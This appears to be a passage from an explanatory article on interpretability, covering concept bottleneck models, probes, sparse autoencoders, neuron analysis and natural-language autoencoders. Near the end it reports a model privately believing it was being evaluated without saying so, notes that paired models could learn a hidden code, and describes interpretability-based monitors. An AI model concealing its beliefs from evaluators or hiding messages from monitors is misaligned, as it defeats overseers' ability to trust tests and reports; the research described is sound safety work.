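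They also propose a way to reject a bad list before training. For each image, they take the 100 highest-scoring names, convert the scores into probabilities and compute the entropy. The entropy is low if a few names clearly fit the image, and reaches its maximum of ln 100, or about 4.61, if all 100 fit equally well. The test is useful only with some vision-language models. With SAIL, the entropy on ImageNet100 was 3.66 for relevant names, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. With CLIP, it was 4.48 for both relevant names and Roman law, and on the birds, Roman law had slightly lower entropy than the birds' own attributes.

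### Better labels from boxes, grids and a few experts

Shorter concept lists can carry less hidden information. *AnyBottle* (2026) builds a list by repeatedly adding the concept that best explains the model's current mistakes, and uses fewer concepts for easy images than for hard ones. Its accuracy stays close to that of a model without a concept layer. But it counts disagreements with that unrestricted model as mistakes, so it selects concepts that help predict the label, and concepts that carry hidden information can help too.

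Other repairs improve the labels themselves. VLG-CBM uses the boxes from Grounding DINO to discard doubtful detections, and can also train on the part of the image inside a box so that it relies less on the background. On the birds, its concept quality was 0.79, compared with 0.25 for the label-free model. On CelebA and 3dshapes, where Grounding DINO often mislabelled images, its concept quality was lower than the label-free model's.

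*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) shows a labelling model 25 images at a time and asks which contain a concept. For each concept, the paper labels only some images and marks the rest as unknown instead of absent. It draws the images to be labelled from all classes, so that a concept's examples don't all come from a few classes.

The most direct repair is to have experts label a small share of the images. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) observe that CLIP's embedding can be more reliable than the labels it assigns. For example, CLIP's vector for the word "red" may point in the wrong direction even though images of red objects lie close together. In that case, a few images that an expert has labelled "red" can identify the right region.

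They spread the expert's labels with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value from nearby examples and also gives the uncertainty of the prediction. The influence of a labelled image a on another image b depends on the distance between their embeddings:

K(a, b) = α² · exp(−‖z_a − z_b‖² / 2ρ²),

where training sets the scale α and the range ρ. With both equal to 1, an image at a distance of 0.5 has a weight of 0.88, and one at a distance of 3 has a weight of 0.01. Far from every labelled example, the prediction is uncertain, and this uncertainty helps to choose which concepts the expert should label next. A linear head then trains on the predictions for all the images.

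Debole and colleagues tested this method on four datasets. With expert labels for as little as 1% of the images, it predicted concepts more accurately than models that relied on the vision-language model alone, and its confidence matched its accuracy better. More labels improved it further.

The method still assumes that images with similar embeddings share the concept. Two photographs of the same bird species will usually have similar embeddings, so a "white tail" label can spread from one to another where the tail is hidden. The prediction for the second photograph is then based on the species, even though the expert labelled the first correctly.

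## Language models: finding concepts in networks trained without concept labels

Even when CLIP supplies the concept labels, someone lists the concepts before training. Language models are usually trained without such a list. They learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, and that objective doesn't refer to any human concept. To find out whether a model represents a concept, such as the tone of a review or the country a city belongs to, researchers have to look for it after training.

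Researchers do most of this searching in the model's activations. For each token, the model keeps a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer reads this list and adds to its values. The activation at a given layer is the list at that point.

### Probes and concept vectors

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from the activations of a finished network. Researchers run the network on labelled examples, record the activation h for each one, and fit

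p(concept | h) = σ(w·h + b).

Training the probe changes only the weights w and the constant b, and the network stays fixed. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain information about the concept. The weights also define a direction in activation space, called a concept vector. Researchers can move an activation along this direction and see how the output changes.

In 2020, Koh and colleagues compared concept bottleneck models with probes fitted to ordinary image networks that had learned only to identify birds or grade arthritis. On the birds, the probes got 9% of the concept labels wrong and the bottleneck models got 3% wrong. The F1 score, which gives no credit for correct "absent" answers, was 0.77 for the probes and 0.92 for the bottleneck models. On the knee X-rays, the best probe had a typical error of 0.68 of a grade, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models.

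A gap is to be expected, because concept training adjusts the whole network, while a probe adjusts only its own weights. The bird figures also don't show that either network detects wings or beaks. Every bird of a species has the same concept labels, so a probe can recover many concepts from the species, which the ordinary network had learned to recognise.

### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

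Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for whether a review is positive and one for whether it mentions food, and the later layers use only the first. A probe would detect mentions of food perfectly, but setting the food number to 0 would not change the model's output.

A flexible probe can also succeed by memorising. Researchers check for this with a control task. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same in the training and test data, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well has learned which word gets which label. A real concept should be much easier to predict than the control labels. Passing this check makes it more likely that the model encodes the concept, but doesn't show that the model uses it.

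To test whether a model uses a concept, researchers need a causal edit, in which they change the activation and observe the output. Koh and colleagues point out that a direction can predict a concept well even if moving along it doesn't change that concept alone. In the review example, suppose that positive reviews often mention food and that the food number is noisy. The best probe for food will then give some weight to the "positive" number too, say w = (0.6, 0.8). Moving one unit along w raises the "positive" number by 0.6, so the output changes. The edit seems to show that the model uses the food concept, but the output changed only because the "positive" number did.

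A good edit must therefore change the intended property and leave the others unchanged, much as localisation requires of corrections in the bird models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) describes RAVEL, a benchmark that scores both requirements. For example, researchers replace part of the activation for "Paris" with the corresponding part for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score averages the two results, so an edit that changes nothing should get about 0.5.

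### More concepts than numbers

In an ordinary network, it is often impossible to read a concept from a single unit, because one unit can respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls the most famous example, a unit in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The superposition hypothesis explains such units by supposing that a network stores more concepts than it has numbers. Each concept j has its own direction f_j, and an activation is a sum

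x = Σ_j a_j f_j,

in which most of the strengths a_j are 0. Take three concepts and only two numbers, with the directions 120° apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

If only the second concept is present, the activation is (−0.5, 0.87). Its dot product is 1 with f₂ and −0.5 with each of the others. Setting the negative dot products to 0 gives the right answer for all three concepts, even though the activation's first number is nonzero whichever concept is present. If the first two concepts are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both concepts register at half strength. The scheme therefore works well only when few concepts are present at once.

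### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the separate directions. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths z, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Σ_j z_j d_j, where d_j is the learned direction of feature j. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|.

The second term favours explanations with few active features. Here λ is the weight on sparsity and is unrelated to concept labels. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on activations of 2,304 numbers each from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model.

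The features have no names, so another language model reads the passages in which a feature is strongest and writes a description, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". People then treat the description much like the label on a concept unit.

The impossibility theorem rules out recovering factors from unlabelled data alone, so sparsity is the extra assumption meant to make the features identifiable. But Korznikov and colleagues cite classical results that, even with sparsity, a dictionary may not be identifiable when the assumptions about the data are weak.

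The sparsity penalty can favour features that stay off in cases their names should cover. Suppose "bird" and "penguin" have perpendicular directions b and p of length 1, and a passage about penguins has the activation b + p. An autoencoder with one feature for each direction needs both at strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ. If the penguin feature instead points along (b + p)/√2, it can reconstruct the activation by itself at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both solutions reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training pushes the autoencoder towards the second, in which the "bird" feature stays at 0 for penguins.

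This is called feature absorption, and Korznikov and colleagues cite a study of it by Chanin and colleagues. The usual test of a feature's description would probably not catch it. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, a language model receives the description and 100 passages, 50 that activate the feature and 50 random ones, and has to pick out the ones that activate the feature. Few random passages mention penguins, so the description "bird" can get a nearly perfect score for a feature that fires on every bird except penguins.

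### Sparse features against ordinary probes

Labelled concepts provide a harder test. If each feature stands for one concept, a classifier should be able to find the right feature from a few labelled examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 113 yes-or-no datasets, on tasks that included identifying front-page headlines and recognising basketball players from their names.

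For each dataset, they took Gemma-2-9B's activations on the last token and picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. They fitted a linear classifier to those features and compared it with five standard methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network. Most of these methods used the activations directly.

The researchers then tried every method on each dataset and kept whichever did best on validation data. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, they chose the sparse features for 14 of the 113 datasets. Including these features as an option slightly lowered the average test score.

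Sparse features should help most when data are poor, so the researchers also cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half of the labels. None of these changes gave sparse features an advantage on average. Sparse features also did worse than logistic regression on most of eight tasks in which the test data differed from the training data, for example by being in another language.

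These results count against the idea that a typical human concept has its own feature. They don't prove that the features are wrong, because an autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, so a classifier restricted to its features has less information than one that is given the whole activation.

The descriptions did have some diagnostic value. One task was to tell whether a text contained the phrase "living room". The eight features that differed most between "yes" and "no" examples included one for mentions of living rooms and another for materials used in scientific experiments. A language model ranked the eight by relevance, and keeping only the top one raised the AUC on the shifted data by 0.024. The same procedure raised the AUC by 0.052 on a second task, but the researchers concluded that a third task needed all eight features.

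Kantamneni and colleagues also list earlier successes, in which other researchers used sparse features to remove bias from classifiers, find unwanted features in a model of human preferences, and stop a model from writing a certain kind of code when labelled data were scarce. Each study examined one example in detail, and some made more rigorous comparisons than others. Kantamneni and colleagues found that they could use sparse features to detect spurious correlations and badly labelled data, but simpler methods gave similar results.

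### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual tests can distinguish a good autoencoder from a bad one. They began with artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct sparsity and number of features.

One type of sparse autoencoder, TopK, keeps a fixed number of features for every input. It recovered 99.9% of the true features when all of them were equally common. This is the clearest result in favour of sparse autoencoders, since it shows that they can find the true directions when their assumptions hold. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. For one of them, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match.

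In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

Features can reconstruct activations well and still be wrong, because a large enough set of meaningless directions can rebuild almost anything, just as enough random phrases preserved the CLIP embedding. Among 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, the one nearest to a given activation has a cosine of about 0.34 with it and accounts for about 12% of its variance. Subtracting that part and repeating the step 20 times would leave roughly 0.88²⁰, or 8%, of the variance unexplained.

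The researchers then deliberately restricted the training of some autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B. In one version, they froze every decoder direction at its random starting value. In a milder version, each direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In a third, they froze the encoder weights, which largely determine when each feature is active. The table gives the share of variance explained and the score for editing facts.

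| Version | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Directions fixed at random values | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.60 | 0.63 |

(The two columns come from different types of autoencoder.) The descriptions scored about the same in the milder version (0.88) as in the fully trained one (0.90). Predicting a labelled concept from the single best feature was about 70% accurate with both full training and fixed random directions, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match any given concept by accident.

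They conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders, but this is mainly true of the milder version, which is not very random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept it has moved towards, whereas two random directions of 2,304 numbers typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Fully fixed directions did much worse at reconstruction. They also did worse at editing, where the comparison should start from 0.5 rather than 0. Single-feature prediction failed most clearly as a test, because it could not separate learned directions from random ones.

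Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model intact. They cite a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues, which reports that sparse autoencoders can interpret language models whose weights are random. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method.

### Reading the neurons directly

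Some researchers now doubt that a second network is necessary. Each layer of a language model also has thousands of units called neurons, each of which adds a fixed list of numbers to the activation when it is active. Researchers had largely given up on interpreting neurons one at a time because so many seemed to have several meanings.

In an essay, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers gave up too soon on interpreting individual neurons. A neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and these two "poles" can have different jobs. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an earlier model. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis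 and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

In a follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested written descriptions of neurons in a related model. A judge that read only the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. As with the penguins, a comparison with random text shows little about how the judge would do on near misses. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

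Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what neurons add to the output. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. One neuron adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automatic description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention "John". Whether its label is right therefore depends on whether the label is meant to describe the neuron's inputs or its effect.

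A neuron that responds to only one kind of input may also not match any concept that people would have listed. Cammarata describes one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain either string. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues found much the same when using sparse features to detect labelled concepts.

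The number of neurons is another obstacle. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises about twentyfold. Even if every neuron were easy to interpret, a person would have far more to interpret in a large model.

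Even if the neurons were clean, superposition could still occur elsewhere in the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the activations passed between layers, where there is more need for compression. Linsefors doesn't expect it in the neurons, because packing concepts together everywhere would create too much interference.

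### Concepts that conflict with what the network has learned

The methods so far test whether a network represents a given concept. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse features to test whether the list of concepts is itself inadequate.

Their example is a person who believes the Earth is flat and describes places by their distance from the North Pole and from the South Pole. This person expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But on a round Earth, going deeper underground shortens both distances, measured along the sphere at that depth. The two known concepts can therefore change together because of depth, a concept the person doesn't include.

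To look for such conflicts, the researchers take a direction for each known concept from a concept bottleneck model and directions for possible unknown concepts from a sparse autoencoder. Let Z be the similarity between two known concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be their similarities to an unknown one, all between −1 and 1. The three are frustrated if

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ · S₂).

For instance, if Z is −0.5, S₁ is −0.6 and S₂ is −0.7, the product of S₁ and S₂ is +0.42, which has the opposite sign to Z. The pair's frustration score is the largest such product, ignoring its sign, over all the sparse features. Averaging over all pairs gives a score for the whole concept list.

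The researchers don't measure similarity by the ordinary angle between directions, because many sparse features have nothing to do with the label. They train a separate classifier to predict the label from activations and compare directions by their effect on it. If p is the classifier's probability and g is the gradient of its logit, the similarity between directions q and d is proportional to the average of

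p(1 − p)(g·q)(g·d)

over examples near the decision boundary. It is positive if small steps along q and d tend to push the prediction the same way. With a linear classifier, g would be the same everywhere, every similarity would be 1 or −1, and S₁ · S₂ would always have the same sign as Z. Frustration can therefore appear only if the effect of a direction varies between inputs.

The researchers simulated the example 50 times with a round Earth and 50 times with a flat one, where depth is unrelated to the two distances. The label was whether a buried treasure lay within a certain radius. The score was significantly higher for the round Earth (p = 0.0054), while the same score based on ordinary angles did not differ significantly (p = 0.118). This supports their measure, though getting a significant result with only one of the measures doesn't prove that the two differ. They also report finding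 frustration in real language and vision tasks, where adding the missing concept changed how the model arranged the known ones.

The score can't replace a test of completeness. On the flat Earth, the label still depends on depth, but the theory predicts no frustration because depth doesn't conflict with the other concepts. The score also uses the strongest conflict among all the sparse features, and a long list will probably contain some conflict by chance, so a single value has to be compared with a reference, such as the flat Earth in the simulation.

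### Describing activations in words

Another approach describes an activation in sentences instead of as a list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of the language model under study. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other estimates the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the estimate as close as possible to the original.

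This objective doesn't explicitly reward true or readable descriptions. The two copies could in principle learn a shared code in which the choice of words carries information that the sentences don't express, just as a score of 0.6 instead of 0.9 carried extra information in the leaky concept unit. Rewording a description without changing its meaning would help expose such a code, because it would make the reconstruction worse.

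The researchers found that the descriptions nevertheless became more informative during training in three models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. For example, the descriptions included a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The researchers checked these cases with independent methods, which is necessary whenever training doesn't require descriptions to be true.

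A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, uses one linear map per layer to convert an activation into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some of the data used to compute these maps added a lot of noise. A version that discards the noisiest data more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

These tools fit a wider change in what researchers expect to achieve. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more direct work on safety problems by December 2025. Lindsey (2026) later announced a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but it now concentrates more on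 work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. According to Lindsey, completely explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors for released models on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
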